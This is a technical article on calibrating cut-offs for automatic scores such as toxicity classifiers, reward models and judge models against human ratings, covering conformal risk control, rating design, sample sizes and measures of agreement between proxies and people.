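# Using Automatic Scores in Place of Human Ratings to Set Thresholds on Model Outputs

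## What a proxy score stands in for, and what calibration means here

People can judge whether a language model's output is toxic, wrong or unhelpful, but they cannot judge every output. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) describes assessment by human experts as the gold standard, but prohibitively costly and slow. Developers therefore use a proxy score, a number that a program computes for any output at almost no cost. They accept an output when its score falls on the right side of a cut-off, which they choose using a limited sample of human-rated outputs.

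Suppose the operator of a chatbot that answers questions from the public is worried about toxic replies. The operator can pay people to rate the replies to perhaps a thousand prompts, but an openly available toxicity classifier such as Detoxify can score every reply.

*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) supplies a convenient notation for this case. A user sends a prompt x and the chatbot produces an output y. The operator wants to control the human rating r(y), which is the toxicity that people assign to the output, with higher numbers worse. This rating is slightly random because two people may rate the same reply differently. In a public dataset from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, up to ten people labelled each of about 2 million reader comments, and r(y) can be the average of such labels. The proxy score is r_m(y), with m for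 machine. The calibration set consists of prompts and outputs that have both scores. For the unseen prompts that the chatbot receives in use, only r_m(y) is available. The chatbot may send a reply if r_m(y) is below a threshold λ, and it abstains if no reply passes.

The operator also picks two numbers in advance. The target level α is the largest risk the operator will accept, where risk means some summary of human-rated harm over many prompts. The confidence level 1 − δ concerns the luck of the sample. Writing λ̂ for the threshold that a procedure picks from the calibration set, the aim is

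P( risk at λ̂ ≤ α ) ≥ 1 − δ.

If the operator sets α = 5% and δ = 0.05 and repeats the whole procedure many times, with fresh prompts and ratings each time, at least 95% of the resulting thresholds should keep the true risk at or below 5%. This guarantee does not apply to any single reply.

### Why a raw score will not do

A score of, say, 0.8 has no fixed meaning, which is the problem with skipping the ratings and simply rejecting everything above it. Chen and colleagues give the example of a sentence with a toxicity score of 0.85, which could be very toxic in a workplace conversation but acceptable in historical research. The documentation for OpenAI's *Moderation*, a free classifier of harmful content, shows a frame from a war film that scores 0.86 for violence. A film archive would presumably keep the frame, while a children's app would reject it. OpenAI tells developers to treat the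 scores as signals for their own policy rather than as automatic blocking decisions.

*FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds this dependence on setting into a moderation model. It defines five tiers of severity, of which a strict platform permits only the mildest and a loose one permits the mildest three. On the model's scale of 0 to 100, the default cut-offs are 20 for strict platforms, 40 for moderate ones and 60 for loose ones, so a reply that scores 50 is allowed only on a loose platform.

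People can also mistake a score between 0 and 1 for a probability. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that the scores from Perspective API, Jigsaw's widely used toxicity classifier, don't correspond to how common toxicity is, how severe it is, or what share of annotators would agree. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset in which half the texts were toxic. Even if a score of 0.8 meant an 80% chance of toxicity in that dataset, it would mean a much lower chance for the chatbot's replies if only 2% of them are toxic. Assuming that toxic texts are otherwise alike in both settings, and that harmless texts are too, the odds fall from 4 to 1 in favour to about 12 to 1 against, a chance of roughly 7.5%.

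A further problem arises with reward models, which score replies by how much people would like them, so higher is better. Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, where people preferred one reply to the other. The standard Bradley–Terry objective depends only on the difference between the two scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that the absolute value therefore has no intrinsic probabilistic meaning. Suppose two replies to prompt A score 1 and 2, two replies to prompt B score 3 and 4, and the cut-off is 2.5. Only B's replies pass. Adding 3 to both of A's scores would make all four replies pass, without changing the training loss or any comparison between replies to the same prompt.

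*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) used six reward models to keep the top 30% of a pool of human-rated replies to many prompts. The kept replies had a mean helpfulness of 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale of 0 to 4, compared with 2.83 for a random choice. Subtracting from each score the average score of separate reference replies to the same prompt lowered the quality of the selection for all six models. So the differences in score between prompts carried information about quality on that dataset, although training on pairs does nothing to ensure this.

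The last difficulty is that a proxy may rank outputs differently from people, and no cut-off can fix that. In Jigsaw's early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. An operator who raises the threshold far enough to allow that sentence also allows every real insult with a lower score. Hartmann and colleagues report a comparison of Perspective scores with human coding of incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. The highest F1 at any cut-off was 0.33, where F1 is a measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms. Part of that failure comes from using a toxicity score to measure incivility, which is different from toxicity.

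Ranking quality can also vary within one tool. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports that the company's moderation model has an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.950 for sexual content and 0.637 for threatening harassment. A value of 1 means that every text labelled as belonging to the category scores above every other text. The measure depends partly on how common each category is in the test data, so the gap is only a rough guide to the difference in ranking quality.

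### Two meanings of "calibrate"

In work on risk control, calibrating means choosing the cut-off so that human-rated risk stays within a target, without changing the scores themselves. *Learn then Test* (2021) uses the word this way in its subtitle.

Elsewhere in machine learning, "calibration" usually means transforming scores so that they can be read as probabilities. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) defines a reward model as calibrated when, among responses with score s, the fraction that people truly prefer equals s. If the toxicity classifier were calibrated in this sense, people would find 20 of every 100 replies with a score of 0.2 to be toxic.

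A common recipe for the transformation appears in Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*. They asked a language model whether a proposed answer was true and took as raw score z the gap between its internal scores for "True" and "False". On 500 questions with known answers they then fitted the curve

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(az + b)),

which turns z into an estimated probability that the answer is correct. If a is positive the curve only rises, so it reorders nothing. Every cut-off on p matches some cut-off on z, and the sets of answers that a developer could choose to accept are exactly the same as before.

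A good probability lets you choose the cut-off directly from the penalties for making an error and for declining to answer. If an error has a penalty of 1 and declining has a penalty of 0.1, the best rule is to answer whenever the probability of being correct exceeds 0.9. *Trusted Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) states this result in general form. The rule depends on accurate probabilities, and fitting a curve to a few hundred examples does not by itself guarantee that errors will stay within a target.

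Risk control has the opposite limitation, because it controls only an average rate. If a threshold lets 60 replies through and 3 are toxic, the average is 5%. But all three might be among the ten replies with scores nearest the threshold, where the rate would be 30%. Estimating the chance that a particular reply is toxic requires probability calibration. From here on, "calibration" alone means choosing a threshold.

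Calibration in this sense is attractive because its guarantee holds even when the proxy is bad. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes risk control as holding whatever the quality of the underlying model, and the theorem in Chen and colleagues lets machine and human ratings disagree arbitrarily. But a poor proxy makes the chatbot less useful, because the threshold has to be so strict that the chatbot declines most prompts or generates many replies before one passes. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, this problem shrank as the rank correlation between the two ratings rose from 0.57 to 0.78. The "human" ratings in those experiments came from Detoxify, and the proxy was a copy of Detoxify retrained on a skewed sample, so the result checks the mathematics but provides little evidence about real raters.

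### Accepting single outputs and estimating an average

We can use a proxy score to decide which of a chatbot's replies to send, or to estimate how toxic the chatbot is on average. The same proxy can be adequate for one use and bad for the other.

For the second job Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, consider a small set with both human labels and machine verdicts and a large set with machine verdicts only. Let θ be the true share of toxic replies, q₁ the share of toxic replies that the machine catches and q₀ the share of harmless ones that it clears. The machine then flags a share

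p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

Suppose q₁ and q₀ are both 90%. If half of all replies are toxic, p is 50%, which matches the true rate even though one verdict in ten is wrong. Used as a gate, the same machine would let through a tenth of the toxic replies. If 5% of replies are toxic, p is 14%, nearly three times the true rate, and collecting more machine verdicts makes the estimate more precise without reducing the bias. The operator can use human labels on the small set to correct an average for this bias, but not to identify which of the unrated verdicts were wrong.

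### Risk among accepted answers and risk over all prompts

When a proxy score determines whether a chatbot answers or abstains, "the error rate" can mean two things. Suppose the chatbot receives 100 prompts, declines 40 and answers 60, and people judge 3 of the answers bad. The error rate is 3/60, or 5%, among accepted outputs. It is 3/100, or 3%, over all prompts if an abstention counts as zero loss. The second figure is the first multiplied by the acceptance rate, here 60%, which many papers call coverage.

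Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, target the first kind of risk, which they define as expected accepted errors divided by expected acceptances. *Conformal Alignment* (2024) also targets the first kind, with the example of a set of machine-written radiology reports of which at least 99%, say, should be acceptable. Chen, Shen and colleagues use the second kind, since they set r(y) = 0 whenever the model declines to respond.

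A person reading an answer has reason to care about the 5%. An operator counting complaints per thousand prompts may care about the 3%, but that figure can fall without the answers becoming any safer. If the chatbot declined another 30 prompts at random, the expected risk over all prompts would halve to 1.5%, while the remaining answers would be no safer. A chatbot that declines every prompt has zero risk over all prompts, and its risk among accepted outputs is undefined because there are none. Either figure therefore needs the acceptance rate beside it. Counting abstention as zero risk also assumes that declining does no harm, which is doubtful when someone asks for urgent medical help.

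A stricter threshold can only remove answers, so it never raises the risk over all prompts, but it can raise the risk among accepted outputs. If it removes 30 of the 60 answers and only 1 of the 3 bad ones, the risk over all prompts drops from 3% to 2%, while the risk among accepted outputs rises from 5% to 6.7%. Methods for setting thresholds have to account for this, and Wang and colleagues construct an exact case in which a published procedure for limiting the risk among accepted outputs lets that risk exceed the target.

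Both figures so far are averages. An operator worried about rare but very toxic replies can instead limit the average over the worst cases, known as conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). Chen, Shen and colleagues do this using nested sets of candidate replies.

### The same-source assumption

All these guarantees require the calibration cases and later cases to be independent draws from the same source, as if someone had shuffled all the prompts the chatbot will ever receive and given the first thousand to the raters. Some methods need only exchangeability, a slightly weaker condition under which every ordering of the cases is equally likely.

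An operator can easily break this assumption by calibrating on questions from office workers and then opening the chatbot to teenagers, or by collecting a thousand replies from twenty long conversations, which amount to far fewer than a thousand independent cases. The theorem in Chen, Shen and colleagues also requires that the proxy was not trained on the calibration set, and they say its guarantee may not hold once the population of prompts changes.

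Terven and colleagues, for example, fitted their probabilities on one set of trivia questions, TriviaQA, and applied them unchanged to another, NQ-Open. They released an answer only if its estimated probability of being correct exceeded a cut-off, which was 0.65 in one test and 0.85 in the other. On NQ-Open, even their best method for selecting answers scored worse, averaged over the two cut-offs, than declining every question. Under their scoring rule, this means that the share of released answers that were correct fell below the cut-off in at least one test. Automatic grading by exact match, which can mark valid answers wrong, may explain part of the shortfall.

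The proxy also has to stay the same. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version of Perspective, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. A threshold set on the old scores would have meant something different on the new ones.

### Where the methods and the proxies came from

The statistical methods come from conformal prediction, which Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer set out in a 2005 book. It uses held-out labelled cases to build sets of predictions that contain the truth with a chosen frequency. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) extended the goal from containing the truth to keeping an expected loss at a level the user specifies. Separate work on selective prediction studied when a classifier should abstain. *Hierarchical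 Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) combines risk control with selective prediction. It describes the central calibration problem as choosing a threshold that meets a risk limit while answering as many queries as possible.

Proxies for human raters are older than chatbots. In 2002 Papineni, Roukos and colleagues wrote in *BLEU* that human evaluations of machine translation could take months, and offered a score based on human reference translations as an "automated understudy to skilled human judges". BLEU and ROUGE, its counterpart for summaries, compare words and so miss much of the meaning of free-form text. Toxicity classifiers need no reference text. One of them, Perspective, grew out of a collaboration with Wikimedia, opened in 2017 and handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition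 Period* gives 31 December 2026 as its last day. Reward models came into use for training chatbots on human preferences. The newest common proxy is the judge model, a language model that grades outputs by following written instructions. It can assess meaning, which BLEU could not, but *Who judges the judges?* (2026) lists biases that include a preference for its own outputs and sensitivity to the order of the answers.

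## Choosing a proxy and collecting human ratings

A weak proxy mainly makes an operator lose usable answers, so the operator should look for a score that ranks outputs much as people would and is practical to compute for every output. The main kinds of score differ in how much computation they take, what else they require, and how they go wrong.

| Kind of proxy | Cost per output | What it needs | Typical fault |
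|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier, such as Detoxify | One pass through a small model | A ready-made model, or many labelled texts | Errs on texts unlike its training data |
| Reward model | One pass through a larger model | Pairs of replies that people have compared | Scores may not be comparable between prompts |
| Judge model with a rubric (a written scoring guide) | A call to a large model, often taking seconds | Clear criteria, and rated examples to test them on | Verdicts shift with the wording of the instructions |
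| Probability of the answer token | Little beyond the model's own answer | Access to the model's internal probabilities | Overconfidence |
| Agreement among repeated samples | Several extra generations | A way to tell whether two answers agree | Misses mistakes that the model repeats every time |

### Judges, classifiers and signals from the model

Large judge models can be too slow for live use. In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested three large models and CalibEval, a judge they had trained to assess safety, on 1,000 chatbot responses that already had safety labels. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 3 Pro took between two and six seconds per response, while CalibEval took about five milliseconds. The large models caught at least 96% of the unsafe responses but also flagged 39% to 49% of the safe ones. CalibEval caught 94% of the unsafe responses and flagged 6% of the safe ones.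 The large models may have flagged more safe responses because they applied a stricter definition of "unsafe" than the dataset's, which a specially trained judge can learn from the labels.

A bare verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" also leaves the operator with no threshold to move. Ding and colleagues got round this by reading the internal scores z that a moderation model gives to the two possible answers:

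p = e^(z_unsafe) / (e^(z_unsafe) + e^(z_safe)).

If "unsafe" scores 2 and "safe" scores 0, p is 0.88. The operator can set a cut-off anywhere between 0 and 1, but the model learned only one definition of harm and may rank borderline cases badly under another. With a separate cut-off for each setting, the moderation model Qwen3Guard reached an F1 of 83% on prompts under strict rules and 67% under loose ones.

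Ding and colleagues trained FlexGuard on graded severity scores instead. A large judge model scored the training data from 0 to 100 by a rubric, and a smaller model with 8 billion parameters learned to reproduce the scores, so the slow judge is needed only for training. To choose the judge, the researchers compared three models with people who had labelled 1,000 cases from scratch. Doubao-1.6-Pro agreed with the people on 69.9% of prompts and 63.2% of responses, compared with 55.6% and 50.7% for DeepSeek-R1 and 51.8% and 52.8% for GPT-5. Even if only 500 of the cases were prompts, the standard error of each percentage would be about 2 points, so Doubao's lead on prompts is unlikely to be due to chance.

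The judge can still be useful for setting a threshold when agreement is below 70%, because a threshold uses only the order of the scores. The rank correlation between the judge's scores and the five human severity tiers was 0.83 for prompts and 0.81 for responses. If a platform blocks the two worst tiers, errors between those tiers don't change what it blocks.

A judge's errors also tend to cluster in certain kinds of input. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) notes that judges are sensitive to the wording of their instructions and that their reliability varies across inputs. A judge that does well on average may therefore do badly on, say, medical questions.

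An operator can get a score from the chatbot itself by asking it the same question ten times and using the share of answers that agree. This requires ten generations, and the share is noisy. Huang and colleagues estimated the chance that a half-written reply would turn out unsafe by sampling many continuations and having CalibEval grade each. Using 8 continuations instead of 128 changed the safe-or-unsafe decision in 5.6% of cases, and using 16 changed it in 3.6%.

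They then trained ProbGuard to predict this chance directly from the probabilities that the chatbot assigns to its possible next words during the first few steps of a reply. The largest version handles 1,000 cases in 36 seconds and can stop a reply before a user sees much of it. On one test its predictions had a mean squared error of 0.014. Another method, P(True), which uses the probability a model gives to its own judgement, had an error of 0.256, which is worse than always answering "50%", since that gives an error of at most 0.25. P(True) may still rank cases well enough for use with a threshold. ProbGuard's targets were CalibEval's verdicts, so its low error shows agreement with another machine, and an operator would still have to set its cut-off against human ratings.

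### Drawing prompts and generating outputs

A threshold applies to the population of prompts from which the operator sampled, so the operator should first decide which users, languages and period that population covers, and whether a case is one question or a whole conversation. If the chatbot is already running, the simplest method is to draw prompts at random from its logs. Before launch, the operator can collect prompts through a small pilot.

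It also matters whether the operator samples prompts or users. If 5% of users send half of all prompts, about half of a random sample of prompts will come from those users. That suits an operator who wants to limit toxic replies per thousand prompts. An operator who cares about the typical user's experience should sample users first and then draw one prompt from each.

The outputs should come from the system the operator will deploy, with the same model version, system prompt, sampling settings and filters. Shen and colleagues assume that both the small set rated by people and the large set rated only by a judge come from that system. Human ratings of Jigsaw's reader comments can help train a toxicity classifier, but they cannot show how often it misses a chatbot's toxic replies.

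A proxy's error can depend heavily on which model generated the text. Huang and colleagues applied the safety classifier ShieldGemma to the openings of three chatbots' replies to prompts from the same dataset. Its mean squared error was 0.023 for Gemma 2, 0.152 for Qwen3 and 0.166 for Llama 3. Gemma 2 may have produced few unsafe replies, in which case a low risk score would nearly always be right. Even so, an operator who tested the classifier only on Gemma 2's replies would have underestimated its error on Llama 3's.

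Random sampling lets the operator estimate how often failures happen, but it finds few of them. If 2% of replies are toxic, 1,000 random replies contain about 20 toxic ones. Choosing hard cases yields more failures per rating and shows where the proxy goes wrong, but the raw failure rate among those cases can't be used as an estimate of the rate in use.

An operator can have some of both by recording the chance each case had of entering the sample. Suppose the proxy gives high scores to 5% of replies. Raters judge 200 of these and find 60 toxic, then judge 200 of the remaining replies and find 1 toxic. The raw rate is 61 in 400, or about 15%. Weighting each group by its true share gives

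0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 0.5% ≈ 2.0%.

This estimate depends heavily on the single toxic reply in the low-scoring group, and a second one would raise it to about 2.5%. Attack prompts that testers wrote by hand can't be weighted this way because nobody knows what share of real traffic they represent, so testers can use them to prove that a failure is possible but not to measure how common it is.

Ding and colleagues made half of their benchmark benign and divided the rest equally among four levels of severity, so that each cut-off had enough cases on both sides. That design is sensible for comparing moderation models, but it can mislead when setting a threshold for use, because F1 depends on the proportion of unsafe texts. A filter that catches 90% of unsafe texts and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones has an F1 of 0.90 when half the texts are unsafe, and about 0.26 when 2% are.

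### How many raters, and how to combine them

Three to five ratings per item is common practice, according to *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026). The right number depends on what the operator wants to learn.

For an average over many outputs, one rating each is the most efficient choice. Let σ_b² be the variance between outputs in their true average rating, and σ_w² the variance of individual raters around that average. With n outputs and k independent ratings of each, the variance of the overall mean is

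(σ_b² + σ_w²/k) / n.

If the operator can afford B ratings in total, then n = B/k and the variance becomes (kσ_b² + σ_w²) / B, which is smallest at k = 1. Suppose two raters' scores for the same output correlate at 0.39, a figure that *PainterBench* (2026) takes from ratings of the creativity of drawings. Using three raters per output instead of one would then make the standard error about a third larger for the same money.

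Some experiments also favor spreading ratings over more items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), spreading a fixed budget over more items beat concentrating it on fewer in all 15 budget settings tested, significantly so in 14. The best number of ratings per item can also depend on whether a model supplies a starting estimate. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), which used crowd workers to check explanations of neurons, two raters per image worked best for most budgets, but one was enough when an image model supplied that estimate.

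But *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that collecting as many as 100 ratings per item can make comparisons between two models more reproducible for the same total budget. Pandita and colleagues offer a partial explanation. In two of their three datasets, measures that compare the whole spread of ratings needed only 1,000 ratings in total to detect a difference between models, but worked best with 40 to 100 per item. Measuring how people's opinions divide over each output requires many ratings per output.

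The same applies when the operator needs a dependable score for each output, for example to test whether a proxy ranks outputs correctly. If ρ₁ is the correlation between two single ratings, the reliability of an average of k ratings is

ρ_k = kρ₁ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ₁).

With ρ₁ = 0.39, it takes five raters to reach a reliability of 0.75. *PainterBench* estimated its own correlations in a pilot with 30 drawings, allowed for the uncertainty of such a small pilot, and chose twelve raters.

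The operator's choice of how to combine ratings determines what counts as harm. Suppose 30% of people would find any given reply toxic. The average rating is then 0.30. If the operator instead counts a reply as toxic when most of its raters say so, the expected toxicity rate for the same replies is 30% with one rater, about 22% with three, 16% with five, and close to zero with a very large panel. A majority vote discards the information that a minority objected, which an average keeps. The operator therefore has to fix the number of raters and the voting rule along with the target level α, because the meaning of a 5% limit depends on both.

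Disagreement may also depend on who is on the panel. D3code, one of the datasets Pandita and colleagues used, contains judgements of offensiveness from 4,309 people in 21 countries. An operator who keeps individual ratings and anonymous rater identities can check whether a reply that is rated mild on average offends most people in one group.

Raters are a sample too, and many operators use too few of them. If the share of replies each rater flags varies with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points because some raters are more severe than others, using four raters adds a standard error of 2 points, however many replies they read. By comparison, ordinary sampling error is only about 1.1 points for 400 independent ratings and a true rate of 5%. Pandita and colleagues found this effect in a toxicity dataset where the same people rated all 20 comments in a batch. In their simulation, detecting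 a difference in accuracy between two simulated models took 500 ratings when the batches were ignored and 2,500 when they were accounted for.

*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) proves that a larger panel of raters is not always more reliable than a smaller one. For example, if most people misread a sarcastic reply, adding raters makes it more likely that the majority will be wrong.

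People can label items much faster when a model suggests labels first. For their benchmark, Ding and colleagues had people check and correct a language model's labels, which raised the pace from about 25 to 90 items per annotator-hour. But people may accept a suggested label when they are unsure, which would make any proxy that resembles the suggesting model look better than it is. Ratings for a calibration set are therefore safer when people produce them without seeing a machine's answer.

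### When several ratings are defensible

A careful rater can sometimes see good reasons for two different ratings. For example, a reply that quotes a slur to criticise it might be rated toxic or harmless, depending on how the rater reads the instructions. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when the rating form allows only one answer.

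Guerdan and colleagues contrast this forced choice with asking raters to select every answer they consider reasonable. Suppose 10% of raters choose "toxic" and 90% choose "not toxic", but 30% of the second group would have selected both if allowed. Then 37% of raters consider "toxic" reasonable, but the forced-choice data show only the 10%. A cautious operator might block the reply at 37% and let it through at 10%. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the share of raters who consider each answer reasonable cannot be recovered from forced-choice data unless the form tells raters what to do when both answers fit.

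People and judge models may also break such ties differently, which distorts comparisons between judges. Across 11 rating tasks and nine models, Guerdan and colleagues found that validation with forced-choice ratings could select a judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one their method selected. On a toxicity task in an earlier version of the study with eight models, the best judge, Mistral Small, ranked seventh under forced choice. The researchers had no human "select all" answers for these tasks, so they simulated them under a range of assumptions. The experiment therefore shows how large the error can be, but not how often real raters would produce one that large.

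The easiest remedy is to write better instructions. An operator can add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable, or state which reading should win. If neither is possible, Guerdan and colleagues recommend collecting "select all" ratings. For an existing forced-choice dataset, they suggest collecting both kinds of rating on a small subset. In their experiments, 100 of these paired ratings worked almost as well as complete information. Their method covers only scales with a few fixed options, so it does not directly apply to a severity score from 0 to 100.

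### Keeping the calibration set apart

An operator should not set the threshold using the same rated examples that were used to train a proxy, choose among proxies or improve a judge's instructions. The proxy will have adapted to those examples and will make mistakes on them less often than on new ones.

This can happen without training in the usual sense. Suppose an operator tries 20 versions of a judge's instructions on 100 rated replies, and each version truly agrees with people 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the best version will score about 78% on those replies by luck. If the operator then sets the threshold on the same replies, too few toxic ones appear below it, so the threshold is too lenient.

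*Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents AutoCalibrate, a method that uses human ratings to write a judge's instructions. GPT-4 drafted scoring criteria from small samples of expert-rated texts. The researchers kept the drafts whose scores correlated best with the expert ratings, had GPT-4 revise them using cases where its scores strongly disagreed with the experts', and chose the final version by its correlation with the same ratings. On news summaries, the average rank correlation with human ratings was 0.638, compared with 0.578 for GPT-4 without criteria. The improvement may well be worth the effort, but because these ratings shaped the judge's instructions, setting its threshold needs fresh ones.

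The data should be split by prompt or by whole conversation, because two replies to one prompt often share the same problem. Ding and colleagues removed duplicates between their training data and their benchmark by exact text matching, which misses a copy with one comma changed. They describe the 1,000 cases used to choose their judge as held-out in one place and as a sample of the training corpus in another. Those cases could help to choose a judge, but not to set a threshold for a model trained on that corpus. The researchers reserved a separate validation set for setting the threshold.

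### How many ratings are enough

Suppose people rate n independently drawn outputs and find no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)^n. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, the operator needs that chance to be no more than 5%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For a rate of 5% this takes 59 ratings, for 1% it takes 299, and for 0.1% it takes 2,995. As a rule of thumb, n clean ratings show that the rate is below about 3/n.

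These are minimum figures, and planning for them is risky. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 ratings without a failure. The operator can still show a rate below 5% with up to one failure in 93 ratings, or up to four in 181. The same chatbot would pass the 181-rating test about 96% of the time. The counts also assume that the operator fixed the threshold beforehand. If the target applies to accepted outputs and the chatbot answers 60% of prompts, getting 59 accepted answers takes about 99 prompts.

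Published work often uses a few hundred labels. Ding and colleagues used 400 cases to pick the cut-off with the best F1, and Terven and colleagues used 500 questions to estimate the two parameters of a probability curve. Both tasks are less demanding than proving an upper limit on the failure rate, which neither study did. If a random sample contains no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.5% for 200 ratings and 0.6% for 500. With 10 failures in 400 ratings (2.5%), the bound is about 4.2%. A few hundred labels can therefore support a target of 5% if the chatbot's true failure rate is comfortably lower, but they cannot support a target of 0.1%.

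Some guarantees need far more labels. The method of Chen and colleagues uses the worst human rating among all the candidate replies that pass the threshold, so people must rate every candidate. Their experiment, which used a classifier in place of human raters, calibrated on 6,000 prompts with up to 32 candidates each, or up to 192,000 ratings. At 25 items an hour, one person would need 7,680 hours to rate that many, or nearly four years of full-time work. At the $0.004 per rating that *Beyond Top Activations* reports for crowd workers rating images, the ratings would cost $768, but judging a long reply properly takes longer than rating an image.

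Rating every candidate gives a guarantee that holds however the operator picks among the replies that pass. An operator who fixes the selection rule in advance needs far fewer ratings. If the chatbot always generates its full set of candidates and considers only the one with the lowest toxicity score, people need to rate only that reply for each prompt, which cuts the number of ratings from 192,000 to 6,000.

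## Checking the proxy against the human ratings

Before relying on the proxy, the operator can compare its scores with human ratings of the same outputs. This comparison should not use the ratings reserved for setting the threshold. A proxy can do well on one measure of agreement and badly on another, so the operator should first decide what the proxy is for.

### The same proxy in four jobs

Suppose people rate 1,000 randomly chosen chatbot replies and find 20 harmful. The proxy, with its threshold already set, flags 67 replies.

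| | Harmful by human rating | Harmless by human rating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy flags | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Proxy accepts | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The proxy and the people agree on 949 replies, so its accuracy is 94.9%. That sounds high, but a program that accepted every reply would score 98%. Cohen's kappa allows for this by removing the agreement that chance would produce:

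κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the proxy and the people each kept their own rate of flagging but flagged at random. Here p_e = 0.02 × 0.067 + 0.98 × 0.933 ≈ 0.916, which gives a kappa of about 0.40. Perfect agreement has a kappa of 1, and the program that accepts everything has a kappa of 0.

The proxy's sensitivity is the share of harmful replies that it flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Its specificity is the share of harmless replies that it accepts, here 931 of 980, or 95%. These are q₁ and q₀ in the earlier formula for estimating an average, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses them to describe a judge model.

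This proxy works well as a filter on the replies that users see. It would reduce the share of harmful replies from 2% to about 0.2% (2 in 933), but it would also block 5% of the harmless ones. The proxy is also a good way to choose replies for people to check, since about one in four of the replies it flags would be harmful, compared with one in 50 chosen at random.

But only 27% of the replies it flags are harmful. If an operator collected the flagged replies as examples of harmful text to train another classifier, most of the examples would be harmless. An operator who used the share of flagged replies to estimate how often the chatbot's replies are harmful would get 6.7% instead of 2%.

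Kappa does not distinguish between these jobs, and it depends on how common harm is. If half of the 1,000 replies were harmful and the proxy kept the same sensitivity and specificity, kappa would rise to 0.85 and about 95% of flags would be right, but 50 of the 525 accepted replies (9.5%) would be harmful. Kappa helps decide whether a proxy's labels resemble a person's on a given set of outputs. For a gate, the operator should check the harmful share among accepted outputs and the acceptance rate on a sample that resembles real traffic.

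### Comparing proxies before choosing a threshold

All the figures in the table depend on the threshold, so a measure that covers every threshold at once can help when choosing between proxies. One such measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful output scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

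The weakness of AUROC is that it includes thresholds that nobody would use. Suppose proxy A scores 18 of the same 20 harmful replies above all 980 harmless ones, and the other two below them all. Proxy B scores all 20 above 90% of the harmless replies and below the remaining 10%. Both have an AUROC of 0.90. With A, the operator can catch 18 harmful replies without blocking any harmless ones, but catching the last two means blocking every reply. With B, catching even one means blocking 98 harmless replies, but a slightly stricter threshold then catches all 20. A is better for an operator who can tolerate 0.2% harm among accepted replies, and B is better for one who can tolerate none.

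When people rate severity on a scale, the usual measure is rank correlation, which compares the order of the proxy's scores with the order of the human ratings. It is a sensible first check on whether a threshold could work at all, but it can be high even when the proxy misranks the few serious outputs, because there are so many more mild ones. Suppose a proxy orders 1,000 replies exactly as people do, except that it gives the 20 most toxic replies the lowest toxicity scores. Its Spearman rank correlation is still 0.88, but any threshold that accepts some of the other replies also accepts all 20 of the most toxic ones.

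Rank correlation also misses changes in the level of the scores. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a RAND Corporation tool for testing judge models on rewritten text. In one test, the researchers lengthened ten student essays without changing the content. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the intended scores, but were wrong by an average of 1.3 points on a scale from 1 to 6. Ten essays is a very small sample, but the result illustrates how a cut-off that suits ordinary essays could be wrong for wordy ones.

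### Near the threshold, in the harmful tail and by group

A small change in the threshold affects only the outputs that score close to it, so the operator should check how people rated those outputs. In the worked example, the proxy accepted two harmful replies, and its overall accuracy is the same however far below the threshold they scored. If both were among 40 replies that scored just below the threshold, a slightly stricter threshold would reject all 40, including 38 harmless ones. If both had some of the lowest scores, any threshold strict enough to reject them would also reject too many harmless replies, and the operator would need a better proxy.

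There is also the least evidence about harmful replies. With 18 of 20 harmful replies caught, a 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity runs from about 68% to 99%. Narrowing it to 5 points either side would take about 140 harmful replies, which means rating nearly 7,000 random replies if 2% are harmful. Weighted sampling reduces the number of ratings needed, but some must still come from low-scoring outputs, because these include the harmful replies the proxy misses. If staff rate only the outputs the proxy flags, they can learn that 27% of flags are right, but not how many harmful replies it misses.

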